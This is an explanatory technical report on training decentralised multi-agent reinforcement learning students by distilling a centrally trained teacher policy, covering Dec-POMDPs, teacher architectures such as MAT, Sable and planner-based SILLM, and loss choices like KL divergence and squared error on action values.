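# Guiding decentralised agents with a centrally trained teacher policy

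## Training with a global view, acting on a local one

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots or units in a computer game, learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. In the cooperative case, they all work for the same reward. Each agent learns a policy, which is a rule that turns the information it has into an action or a probability for each possible action. Once deployed, a robot in a swarm has only its own sensors and perhaps a weak radio link, so it must act on a partial view of its environment. During training, however, the swarm usually exists in a simulator, which holds the position and speed of everything in it.

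A centrally trained teacher policy is one way to use the extra information available during training. The teacher reads the complete state of the simulator and chooses actions for the whole team. Engineers also train a separate student policy for each agent to reproduce the teacher's choices using only the information that agent will have when it works alone. They discard the teacher when training ends. The teacher is also called a guider, an expert, an oracle or a privileged policy, and the student is also called a learner.

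### The decision problem

Researchers usually write the task down as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, gives the standard form. There are $n$ agents. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, the global state, which describes the situation in full. Agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$, which depends on the state but usually reveals only part of it, and picks an action $a_i$. All the agents pick at the same moment. The environment then pays the team one shared reward $r(s, \mathbf{a})$, where $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is the joint action, and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$. The team's aim is to make its expected total reward as large as possible:

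$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the policies in use, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

One observation seldom gives an agent enough information to act well, so the agent benefits from remembering its local history $h_i$, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Many published systems use policies that react only to the latest observation, although these can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history, as Amato points out.

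A joint policy gives the probability of every combination of actions by the whole team. It can tie the agents' choices together: half of its probability may lie on "everyone turns left" and the other half on "everyone turns right", with nothing on the mixtures. A factored policy is a joint policy in which each agent draws its action independently, given its own input:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

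Agents that cannot exchange anything while they act need a policy of this form. (Amato reserves the term "joint policy" for the factored kind; here it has the wider meaning.)

If every agent could observe the global state, most of the difficulty would disappear. Given a deterministic policy that maps states to joint actions, each agent could work out the team's action and carry out its own part. Partial observability also makes the problem formally harder. Over a finite number of steps, the fully observed problem can be solved in time polynomial in its size, whereas Amato describes the worst case for the Dec-POMDP as "essentially doubly exponential". Exact solutions are therefore out of reach for nearly every task of practical interest, so the field relies on learning methods with much weaker guarantees.

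### What training may use and deployment may not

In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), agents learn policies using global information, then run them on local information. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes CTDE as the dominant approach to cooperative problems, and as a design principle rather than a single algorithm. Amato traces the idea to work on team decisions in the 1950s, where it seemed natural to derive a solution for the whole team and then give each member a part. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined CTDE. He interprets it broadly to include any information or coordination that is present during learning and absent afterwards.

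One alternative is centralised execution, in which a single controller reads every agent's information and commands them all. This requires fast, reliable communication at every step. The other is decentralised training, in which each agent learns only from its own experience. It needs no simulator, but loses any benefit a simulator could provide.

Most CTDE methods put the global information into a value estimate. A centralised critic receives the histories and actions of all agents and estimates the reward still to come, $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$. In the basic version, the agents act from their own policies, the critic scores the joint action, and each agent's policy then shifts so that actions with high scores become more likely. The direction of the change for agent $i$ is

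$$\nabla_i J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla_i \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\right]$$

where $\nabla_i$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters of agent $i$'s policy. At deployment the critic drops out, because the policies $\pi_i$ never took its output as an input. Amato stresses a point that the word "centralised" tends to obscure: the critic estimates the value of the decentralised policies that the agents currently have, and not of some central policy. So it measures the students by what they can actually do.

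A teacher policy uses the same global information differently from a critic. A critic evaluates the action an agent tried, but the agent must still find better ones by trial and error. A teacher supplies an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation that comes up in training. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) describes the critic as transferring value information and the teacher as transferring action-level knowledge, which may provide stronger guidance.

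A centralised critic may not be enough on its own. Amato reports that, under mild assumptions, centralised critics give the same expected policy updates as critics that each receive only one agent's information, and that the two often perform similarly in experiments. Global information in a critic can even harm learning. In the tiger problem, a standard test, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agents can listen for it, imperfectly, before they open one. A critic that receives only the global state can assign just two values, one for each position of the tiger. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so this critic assigns no benefit to it, and the agents learn to open a door without listening first. A critic that receives both the state and the agents' histories avoids this error.

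Amato calls turning a central solution into a decentralised one "much harder than it seems", and methods that attempt it are still much less common than methods with a critic.

### Copying as a training objective

Distillation means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs. It began as a way to compress neural networks, with a large network as the teacher and a small one as the student. In the multi-agent case, the student is limited by its input more than by its size, because it must match the teacher's outputs without all the information the teacher used.

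To train a copy one needs a measure of how far it is from the original. The usual choice is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which for two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same actions is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. It also depends on their order. Suppose a teacher always goes left and a student goes left or right with equal probability. With the teacher first, the divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With the student first it is infinite, because the student gives probability to an action that the teacher never takes. Copying methods commonly put the teacher first. If $\mu_i(\cdot \mid s)$ is the teacher's distribution over agent $i$'s actions in state $s$, the student for agent $i$ learns by reducing

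$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu_i(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i)\big)\right]$$

averaged over the situations in the training data. The reward $r$ does not appear anywhere in this expression. Whatever the student learns about the task, it learns through the teacher's actions.

### Two meanings of "ideal"

Papers on this subject do not all mean the same thing by the "optimal" joint policy. In *CESMA* (2019), Lin, Debord and colleagues start from the idea that a central expert with full observability could find the optimal strategy for a team. For Amato, the optimal joint policy is the best one that the agents can execute separately. In *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, a paper on single agents, Li, Xie and Lu (2025) state explicitly that "optimal" refers to the student's optimum, since the student generally cannot reach the teacher's.

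Two names keep these apart. The ideal central policy is the best joint policy when all decisions may use the global state. The best decentralised policy is the best joint policy among those in which each agent uses only its local history. Write $J_C$ and $J_D$ for the expected rewards they earn. More information cannot hurt a controller that uses it well, so $J_C$ is never smaller than $J_D$. A team of students with policies $\pi$ then falls short of the central ideal by

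$$J_C - J(\pi) = \underbrace{(J_C - J_D)}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{(J_D - J(\pi))}_{\text{avoidable}}$$

The unavoidable part comes from acting on partial views, so no training method can reduce it while the agents' observations and means of communication stay the same. A better training method could in principle remove all of the avoidable part, which comes from how the agents are trained.

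Comparing the students with their teacher gives only the sum. Separating the parts requires knowing $J_D$, which means solving the Dec-POMDP, and nobody can do that outside small examples. Theory has a similar limitation. Lin and colleagues bound how much worse the students perform than the expert by the length of the task times the rate at which their actions differ from the expert's, plus a constant. If the expert acts differently in two situations that look the same to some agent, that agent must fail to match it in at least one of them, however long training lasts. They conclude that decentralising a policy in such a case always reduces performance, though in some of their experiments the loss was negligible. But their bound counts disagreements with the expert, which are not always harmful, and the best decentralised policy may disagree with the expert quite often and benefit from doing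 so. *Decentralization of Multiagent Policies by Learning What to Communicate* (2019) notes that searching for a distributed counterpart of a central policy does not directly optimise the task's own objective.

### A game with two doors

A small game, invented for this report, illustrates the split between global training and local action with numbers. It turns a single-agent puzzle from the guided policy optimisation paper by Li and colleagues into a team game.

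A prize lies behind one of two doors, with equal probability. It is worth 2 behind the left door and 1 behind the right. Two agents each choose a door at the same time, and the team collects the prize only if both open the door that hides it. Only agent 1 knows where the prize is, and the agents cannot communicate.

A central policy that has agent 1's knowledge sends both agents to the correct door every time and earns $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1.5$ on average. For the decentralised pair, everything turns on agent 2, which has nothing to go on. Let it go left with probability $p$ while agent 1 follows the prize. The team then earns

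$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2p + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 \cdot (1 - p) = 0.5 + 0.5p$$

which is largest at $p = 1$. Agent 2 should always go left, and the team earns 1.0. It gives up the smaller prize altogether to be sure of the larger one.

When the agents copy the central policy, agent 1 has all the information it needs and copies it perfectly. The teacher sends agent 2 left in half of the games and right in the other half, but agent 2 cannot tell which kind of game it is in. Its closest copy, measured by KL divergence, is to choose at random. With $p = 0.5$, the team earns 0.75.

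| Policy | Agent 2's choice | Average if prize is left | Average if prize is right | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal central policy | follows the prize | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Best decentralised pair | always left | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Pair that copies the central policy | left or right at random | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Of the copying pair's shortfall of 0.75, then, 0.5 is unavoidable and 0.25 is avoidable. The avoidable part arises even though the teacher was flawless and the students copied it as closely as their information allowed. The teacher always finds the prize and never has to choose between the two, so its actions don't show that the left prize is worth twice as much. Li and colleagues give the same diagnosis of their single-agent version, where the copying student also earns 0.75 out of a possible 1.0. They explain that information is lost when an objective about actions replaces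 the objective about reward. The imitation gap is the usual term for performance lost because the student lacks information that the teacher acts on. It accounts for the whole 0.75 shortfall in this game, but in larger tasks students also fall short for more ordinary reasons, such as too little data or too small a network.

Reward-based training would treat agent 2 differently. When agent 1 follows the prize, the team earns 1.0 on average if agent 2 goes left and 0.5 if it goes right, so reward-based updates push agent 2 left, towards the best decentralised pair. But these updates can also leave a team stuck. If both agents start out always going right, they earn 0.5, and neither can improve on that by changing alone. A teacher gets them out of this because agent 1 learns directly from it to follow the prize.

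The 0.5 is unavoidable only under the rules of this game. A decentralised pair could earn the full 1.5 if agent 1 could send agent 2 a single bit, or if agent 2 could watch agent 1 set off before making its own choice.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of a teacher with extra information came from work on learning from examples. In *A new learning paradigm*, Vashist and Vapnik (2009) had the teacher supply hidden information, such as explanations and comparisons, along with the training examples. In robotics, Levine and Koltun's *Guided Policy Search* (2013) used trajectory optimisation to find good movements, which then guided the training of neural network controllers for simulated swimming, hopping and walking. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015) made the difference in information explicit. The guiding controllers had the full state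 of a real robot's task, including the positions of objects, while the final policy had camera images and the robot's joint readings. Guided policy search also adapted the teacher to the student, and Montgomery and Levine (2016), in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent*, set an explicit limit on how far the two may differ. For teams, *Fully Decentralized Policies for Multi-Agent Systems* (2017) fitted local policies to the solutions of a central optimiser. In 2019, two papers used central teachers trained by reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues trained one expert on the combined observations of all agents and had the agents copy it, and Chen, in *A New Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distilled policies with access to the full state into local ones. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *CTDS*, named the arrangement "centralized teacher with decentralized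 student" and trained students to match the teacher's estimates of the value of each action. In 2025, Li, Xie and Lu brought back the adaptive teacher in guided policy optimisation, which trains teacher and student together and keeps the teacher close to what the student can imitate. They extended it from single agents to teams in the same year. Their team paper presents the teacher-student approach as recent in multi-agent learning and credits it to CTDS, overlooking the experts of 2019.

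## How the central teacher is built

At every time step, a central teacher has to choose an action for each agent. If each agent has $k$ actions, a team of $n$ agents has $k^n$ joint actions, so the number grows exponentially with team size. For example, a robot on a grid that can move in four directions or wait has 5 actions. Two such robots have 25 joint actions, eight have 390,625, and twelve have more than 244 million. Researchers have found several ways to handle this growth, and the choice of method affects what kinds of coordination the teacher can demonstrate.

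### One learner for every combination

The most direct design treats the whole team as a single agent. It joins all the observations into one long input and learns a value, or a probability, for each joint action. A deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that estimates the value of every action, needs a separate output for each joint action, so eight grid robots would need 390,625 outputs. This teacher can express any form of coordination, because it can give any probability to any combination of actions. But it needs a vast amount of experience. A million trials in a single situation would cover each combination fewer than three times on average, and the network's last layer has no built-in way to represent that two combinations differ only in what one robot does. The design is practical for two or three agents with few actions.

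Lin and colleagues, who point out this growth in the number of outputs, trained their experts with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) instead. Its policy network outputs an action directly rather than a value for every possible action, so it needs only one group of outputs per agent, or 40 outputs for the eight robots. Lin and colleagues left communication out of the expert's training because an expert that already receives all the agents' observations doesn't need messages between them. The students later learned what to tell each other while copying the expert.

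### Separate choices from a shared view

An expert with one group of outputs per agent chooses each agent's action separately. More generally, each agent can have its own network, which takes the global state $s$ as input and, given $s$, samples an action independently of the others. This is a factored policy, and its number of outputs grows only in proportion to the number of agents. A fully observed cooperative task with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy, and any deterministic policy splits into one rule per agent. A factored policy can therefore represent an optimal central policy exactly, although it cannot represent a random choice that the agents share.

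Finding the ideal policy is harder than representing it. Li and colleagues, in their paper on multi-agent guided policy optimisation, give the example of three agents that each name an integer and succeed only if the numbers add up to 10. If all three name 3, the total is only 9, so they may all switch to 4 in the next update and overshoot to 12. Only one should have changed, but they all have the same information and no way to decide which one. They can still reach 10 through random trial and error, but an agent that knew the other two numbers first could name the number that brings the total to 10.

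### Choosing in sequence

An autoregressive teacher gives each agent's choice this kind of input. It picks the actions one after another, and each choice depends on the earlier ones:

$$\mu(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \mu_1(a_1 \mid s)\, \mu_2(a_2 \mid s, a_1) \cdots \mu_n(a_n \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

For the eight robots, the teacher makes eight choices in sequence, each among 5 actions, instead of one choice among 390,625 joint actions. By the chain rule of probability, any joint policy can be written this way, so the design loses no expressiveness. The choices are sequential only inside the teacher's computation, and the agents still act simultaneously in the environment.

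A result called the multi-agent advantage decomposition theorem lets learning proceed agent by agent too. Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, built their system on it. The advantage of an action is the reward expected after it minus the reward expected from the policy's average behaviour. For two agents, write $Q(a_1, a_2)$ for the expected reward of a joint action, $Q_1(a_1)$ for its average over agent 2's replies to $a_1$, and $V$ for the average over both agents' actions. Then

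$$\underbrace{Q(a_1, a_2) - V}_{\text{team's advantage}} = \underbrace{Q_1(a_1) - V}_{\text{agent 1's}} + \underbrace{Q(a_1, a_2) - Q_1(a_1)}_{\text{agent 2's, given } a_1}$$

The term $Q_1(a_1)$ cancels, and the same cancellation works for any number of agents in any order.

Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, use a one-step game that can put numbers on this. The team's rewards are:

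| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks B | −100 | 100 |

If both agents choose at random, $V = (1 + 0 - 100 + 100)/4 = 0.25$. When agent 1 picks B, the rewards average 0 over agent 2's replies, so agent 1's advantage is $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$. If agent 2 then also picks B, its advantage is $100 - 0 = 100$. The two advantages add up to the team's advantage, $100 - 0.25 = 99.75$.

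It follows that if each agent in turn finds an action with a positive advantage, given the actions already chosen, the joint action beats the average. For the eight robots, this means examining $8 \times 5 = 40$ actions. But a joint action that beats the average can still be far from the best. In the game, only A has a positive advantage for agent 1 (+0.25), and the best reply to A is A, so the team collects 1 out of a possible 100. B has a low value for agent 1 only because agent 2 still answers it badly half the time. Once agent 2 answers B with B in more than 50.5% of cases, B is the better first action whatever agent 2 does after A. But agent 2 can learn that reply only while agent 1 still tries B, and as Zhao and colleagues describe, an early loss of 100 can make agent 1 much less likely to do so. Theory guarantees only that such methods reach a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that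 no agent can improve by changing its own part alone, and both (A, A) and (B, B) meet that definition.

### Multi-Agent Transformer and Sable

Wen and colleagues' Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. An encoder reads every agent's observation and relates each one to the others. A decoder then produces the actions one at a time, taking each action as input for the next. In training, the network can process all agents in parallel because their actions are already recorded, but when it runs, it has to process them one at a time.

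Wen and colleagues tested MAT on battles in the computer game StarCraft II. It won an average of 97% of games across the four battles in the hardest category. MAPPO, a standard method with a centralised critic and independently acting agents, won 87%. A variant of MAT whose agents also act independently won 91%, so the decoder accounts for only part of MAT's lead. On eight of the eleven easier battles, all three methods won more than 93% of games.

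The order of the agents can affect how well the team learns. MAT changes the order during training, but searching for the best one takes a lot of computation, since even eight agents have 40,320 possible orders. *Backpropagation Through Agents*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, identifies a related weakness, which is that agents early in the sequence get no direct feedback on how later agents react to their choices. In two small games with reward tables like the one above, a plain autoregressive learner missed the best joint action. It succeeded once the researchers re-encoded the earlier actions as longer vectors, which suggests that the problem was the network and its training, not the form of the policy.

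Zhao, Gao and Li remove the order in which agents choose. Their network computes a shared vector, which they call a consensus, and all agents then choose simultaneously with that vector as an extra input. They report better results than sequential methods on StarCraft II, simulated robots and football. If the network computes the vector without randomness, the agents' choices are again independent given what the teacher sees. Any benefit must then come from easier learning, because the policy is no more expressive than one that chooses each agent's action separately.

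MAT also has no memory, because it reads only the latest observations. Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Performant, Memory Efficient and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Sable, an autoregressive system that remembers. It replaces the transformer's attention mechanism with retention, a running summary of the past that fades at a fixed rate as new information comes in. Across 45 tasks, Sable ranked first on 34 and MAT on 3. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, show where the difference lies:

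| Environment | Sable | MAT | Best method with independently acting agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot warehouse | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Moving particles | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Connecting points on a grid | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Simulated robot bodies | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| StarCraft-like battles | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Foraging | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The last column shows that MAT scored clearly below independently acting agents in three of the six environments, and Sable did so in one. Mahjoub and colleagues attribute Sable's weak result on robot bodies to its learning algorithm, which tends to do worse than competing algorithms on continuous movement. A teacher with a central view therefore won't necessarily perform better than its students could without a teacher.

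Memory explains most of Sable's lead over MAT. When Mahjoub and colleagues removed Sable's memory, it performed about as well as MAT on the tasks they checked. Sable also scales better, processing 6.5 times as many steps per second as MAT with 512 agents. With 1,024 agents, MAT ran out of the graphics processor's 80 gigabytes of memory, while Sable kept running and brought 40% to 50% of the agents to their targets. To work at this size, Sable trains on single time steps, as MAT does, and processes the agents in groups, so its encoder no longer relates every agent to every other. Its lead in reward over MAT was small in these tests. In later experiments by Li and colleagues, MAT did better than Sable in a warehouse with eight agents, and the students guided by MAT did better than those guided by Sable.

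Both systems read the agents' pooled observations and not the simulator's full state, as Li and colleagues note, so the teacher also has no information about anything that no agent observes. Their developers built both systems to control a team directly. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) points out that such policies cannot run on separate agents, because choosing each action requires knowing other agents' actions first. This dependence also makes the policies hard to copy.

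### Generating the joint action as a whole

A teacher can also be learned from recordings of human players or earlier controllers, which often contain several good plans for the same situation. Suppose eight agents all go left in half of the recordings and all go right in the other half. Eight independent policies fitted to these recordings would each go left with probability one half, so all eight would agree only once in 128 attempts on average. A generative model learns the distribution of joint actions, so it can keep the two plans separate.

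Diffusion and flow matching, both familiar from image generation, are two ways to train such a model. A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual corruption of recorded examples. To act, it starts from noise and cleans up all the agents' actions together over several passes. Flow matching, in its simplest form, draws a noise sample $x_0$ and a recorded joint action $x_1$, and takes a point between them, $x_\tau = (1 - \tau)x_0 + \tau x_1$, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1. It then trains a network $v$ to predict the direction from one to the other by reducing

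$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v(x_\tau, \tau, s) - (x_1 - x_0) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

To produce a joint action, the teacher starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions. Either kind of model can represent whatever coordination the recordings contain without putting the agents in an order, but each decision takes several passes through the network. These models also usually produce a sample rather than a ready list of probabilities, which limits what a student can copy.

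A model that only imitates recordings is limited by their quality, so it will reproduce mediocre play along with its mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) avoids this by training diffusion policies on reward instead of recordings. In an 11-against-11 task with a small training budget, one version approached a 70% win rate and beat both MAT and MAPPO. A simple autoregressive policy did much worse than the diffusion policies, perhaps because it lacked features such as MAT's changing order.

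Autoregressive models can learn from recordings too. In *Oryx*, Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues (2025) adapted Sable to recorded data and combined it with value estimates, which let the model favour the better actions in the data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three models of this family, each trained on many tasks at once. Performance improved with network size and then levelled off, sooner in the easier environments. A single model learned quite different team strategies. In a warehouse, its two agents moved quickly through the aisles to find the right shelf, and in another task it sent agents that had finished to a corner, out of the others' way.

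### A planner as the teacher

Some tasks don't need a trained teacher, because a search algorithm can already find good joint actions. The main example is multi-agent path finding, in which many robots have to cross a grid to their goals without colliding. In the "lifelong" version, each robot gets a new goal whenever it reaches its current one, and the aim is high throughput, the number of goals the fleet reaches per time step. Finding optimal paths is NP-hard, so planners for large fleets look for good paths that may not be optimal.

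Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues (2018), in *PRIMAL*, combined reinforcement learning with demonstrations from a planner to train fully decentralised robots. The planners in this early line of work came with strong guarantees but were slow, and several later systems trained on teams of only 8 or 10. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Deploying Ten Thousand Robots*, chose a faster teacher without such guarantees. Their system, SILLM, collects its training data as follows:

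1. The current student policy proposes paths for all robots over the next 15 steps.
2. The planner repeatedly selects a small group of robots and tries to improve their paths. It scores the paths by the cost of the 15 steps plus an estimate of the cost still to come. It makes 5,000 such attempts in under a second.
3. The first move of each robot's improved path becomes the correct answer for what that robot observed.

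Each round produces 15 million pairs of observations and moves, and the researchers ran 12 rounds. As the student improves, it produces better starting paths, which the planner may improve further, so the teacher can improve too.

The students are not fully decentralised. Each robot sees an area of 11 by 11 cells and exchanges messages with the robots in it. It also receives guidance towards its goal that can account for traffic across the whole map. A simple planner called PIBT, which ranks the robots by priority, resolves any collisions that remain.

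Jiang and colleagues trained with 600 robots on small maps and then ran 10,000 on large ones. The table gives throughput on two of the six maps. The score is a method's throughput divided by the best throughput of any method, averaged over all six maps.

| Method | Warehouse | Paris street map | Score | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILLM | 42.24 | 31.00 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| WPPL (planner) | 42.83 | 23.74 | 0.88 | 4.14 |
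| TrafficFlow (planner) | 27.78 | 27.51 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| PIBT (planner) | 19.39 | 15.43 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Follower (learned) | 16.26 | 7.32 | 0.52 | 4.13 |

WPPL won an international robot-routing competition in 2023, and its main component is the planner that taught SILLM. The students nearly match WPPL's throughput in the warehouse in about a twelfth of the time, and they easily beat it in Paris. But much of this success comes from the guidance, and SILLM's figures use the best of three kinds for each map. With plain shortest distances, the students' throughput in Paris is only 18.84, well below WPPL's. TrafficFlow, which is PIBT with traffic-aware guidance and no learning, reaches 27.51 there. In the warehouse, guidance that encourages one-way lanes doubles PIBT's throughput to 39.34, and imitation adds less than 3. Imitation still improved the average score with every kind of guidance.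 It also did better than a basic form of MAPPO, and further training with MAPPO after imitation brought no improvement.

Other work on fleets also relies on imitation. *MAPF-GPT* (2024) uses imitation alone, and its model was competitive with other learned methods on the lifelong task without being trained for it. *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes its successor, MAPF-GPTv2, which adds a second stage of training on data from a central expert. *Work Smarter Not Harder* (2024) reports that simple imitation combined with PIBT's collision handling outperforms large-scale imitation.

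Learned central policies are recent in path finding because the number of robots and the size of the map vary from task to task. Tang, Xiong and colleagues describe theirs, in *RAILGUN*, as the first. A planner can handle such changes without retraining, but it needs an exact model of what each action does, which is easy to write for a grid and very hard for a StarCraft battle. It can work out any coordination within the steps it looks ahead, such as one robot backing out of a corridor to let another through. More computing time can improve its plans without any training, though their quality also depends on how well its cost formula matches the real aim. But unlike a neural network, a planner has no parameters that training could adjust to keep its plans within what the students can copy. In SILLM, the students influence their teacher only through the starting paths they propose.

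## What the teacher passes to the students

SILLM's planner gives each student one correct move per observation. A neural teacher can also supply a value or a probability for every action, the internal features used to compute them and, if it has a critic, estimates of how well things are going. The loss function, the quantity that training minimises, determines which of these the student learns from. The choice matters because a student can match one kind of output closely and still act differently from its teacher.

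### Action values

CTDS, the 2022 system by Zhao and colleagues, is the usual reference case. It builds on value decomposition, a family of methods that learn a separate value function for each agent from one shared reward. Each agent has a network that estimates the value of each action it can take. During training, a mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into one estimate for the team, and the error in that estimate trains all the networks together. VDN, the simplest of these methods, adds the agents' values. QMIX combines them using weights that depend on the global state and are never negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. If each agent takes its own highest-valued action, the team therefore takes the joint action with the highest estimated value. QPLEX keeps this property with a more flexible mixing network.

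In plain QMIX, the agents' networks receive only local observations, even in training. CTDS has two sets of networks. The teacher's networks have unlimited sight and a mixing network. The students' networks have the same design but their own parameters, local observations and no mixing network. Both learn at the same time:

1. The teacher plays the game. Each agent takes the action with the highest teacher value, or occasionally a random one.
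2. The team's reward updates the teacher.
3. The students adjust their values towards the teacher's values for the same situations.

The students' loss is the squared error over all agents and all actions:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{a} \left(\hat{Q}_i(\hat{h}_i, a) - Q_i(h_i, a)\right)^2$$

Here $\hat{Q}_i$ is the teacher's value for agent $i$, and $\hat{h}_i$ is the history that agent would have with unlimited sight. At deployment, each agent takes the action with the highest value in its own student network.

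Zhao and colleagues tested CTDS on StarCraft II battles. They cut the sight range to 2 for the students and for the agents that trained without a teacher. Training lasted 2 million steps, and the results are averages over five runs. The table gives win rates in percent for the version based on QMIX. The last column is the students' improvement over plain QMIX divided by the teacher's improvement.

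| Battle | QMIX without a teacher | Teacher | Students | Share of the teacher's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 21.2 | 66.9 | 48.1 | 59% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 8.8 | 58.8 | 42.5 | 67% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 69.4 | 82.5 | 80.6 | 85% |
| MMM2 | 20.6 | 80.6 | 28.1 | 12.5% |
| 9m_vs_11m | 6.9 | 9.4 | 11.2 | over 100% |

The battle names describe the two sides, so in 5m_vs_6m five marines fight six. The students kept well over half of the gain in three battles but only an eighth of it in MMM2. They also kept little of it in MMM2 with VDN (16%) and QPLEX (6%), compared with 72% and 84% in 5m_vs_6m, so the choice of mixing network doesn't explain the difference. The team in MMM2 combines a medical aircraft with two kinds of ground troops, so the right action for one unit may depend more on units it can't see. No experiment in the paper tests this explanation.

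Zhao and colleagues write that the teacher always wins more often than the students, but their results include exceptions. In 9m_vs_11m, the students won more often than the teacher with both VDN (12.5% against 9.4%) and QMIX. With QPLEX, teacher and students tied at 0.6%, below the 3.1% that QPLEX reached without a teacher. These win rates are too low to show that students improve on a good teacher. More likely, the teacher had not yet learned much worth copying.

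The short sight range also favours CTDS. When Zhao and colleagues varied the range from 1 to 8 in one battle, its advantage over plain QMIX grew as the range shrank. Agents that see most of the battlefield gain less from a teacher that sees all of it.

A student that matches all of the teacher's values learns how much is at stake in each choice. In the game with two doors, agent 2 cannot tell where the prize is. For agent 2, a teacher would value left at 2 and right at 0 when the prize is on the left, and left at 0 and right at 1 when it is on the right. Zhao and colleagues prove that minimising the squared error leads a student to the average of the teacher's values over what the student cannot see, so agent 2 learns 1.0 for left and 0.5 for right. It goes left every time, and the pair earns 1.0 instead of the 0.75 it earned by copying actions.

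This works only if values are on the same scale in every state. QMIX does not guarantee that, because its mixing network can weight an agent's values differently in each state. The values are also based on the teacher making all later decisions, which does no harm in a one-move game but can mislead students in longer tasks.

Another weakness of squared error is that a small error can still change the chosen action. Suppose the teacher values left at 10.0 and right at 10.1. A student that values them at 10.06 and 10.04 has a squared error of only 0.0072 but chooses left. A student that values them at 9.0 and 9.1 has a squared error of 2, nearly 280 times as large, but chooses right, as the teacher would.

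### Action probabilities

A student can instead learn how likely the teacher is to take each action. If the teacher produces values, the usual way to turn them into probabilities is the softmax function:

$$\mu_i(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\hat{Q}_i(s, a)/\tau\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(\hat{Q}_i(s, b)/\tau\right)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best action. With the values 10.0 and 10.1, a temperature of 1 gives the better action a probability of 52%, while a temperature of 0.01 gives it more than 99.99%. The student then reduces the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and its own. At the low temperature, the student with values 9.0 and 9.1, which acts correctly, now has the smaller loss (0.64 against 0.70, if the student's own temperature is 1). The student's values no longer have to match the teacher's scale, and the gap between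 the two actions' values can widen to make the choice clearer.

*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) compared these losses on four single-player Atari games. The teachers were deep Q-networks, and the students had the same network design. In Breakout, students reached 34% of the teacher's score with squared error on the values, 78% when they learned only the teacher's best action, and 95% with KL divergence. KL divergence also gave the best results in the other three games, though the differences were small in two of them. Rusu and colleagues call squared error a poor choice because the best action's value is often only very slightly higher than those of other actions. Zhao and colleagues cite the same paper in support of squared error, because it constrains the student's complete set of values. The Atari students received the same images as their teachers,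 so the experiment could not show which loss works best when students have less information than the teacher.

Learning from the teacher's choices has a drawback when the student is missing information. For example, the student in IGM-DA, a system introduced in *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Jin and Tang, 2022), learns how often the teacher picks each action across all the states that look the same to the student. In the game with two doors, that frequency is one half for each door, whatever the prizes are worth. The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also affects the outcome. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) illustrates that when the teacher comes first, a student that can't match several preferred actions spreads itself between them, and when the order is reversed, it settles on one.

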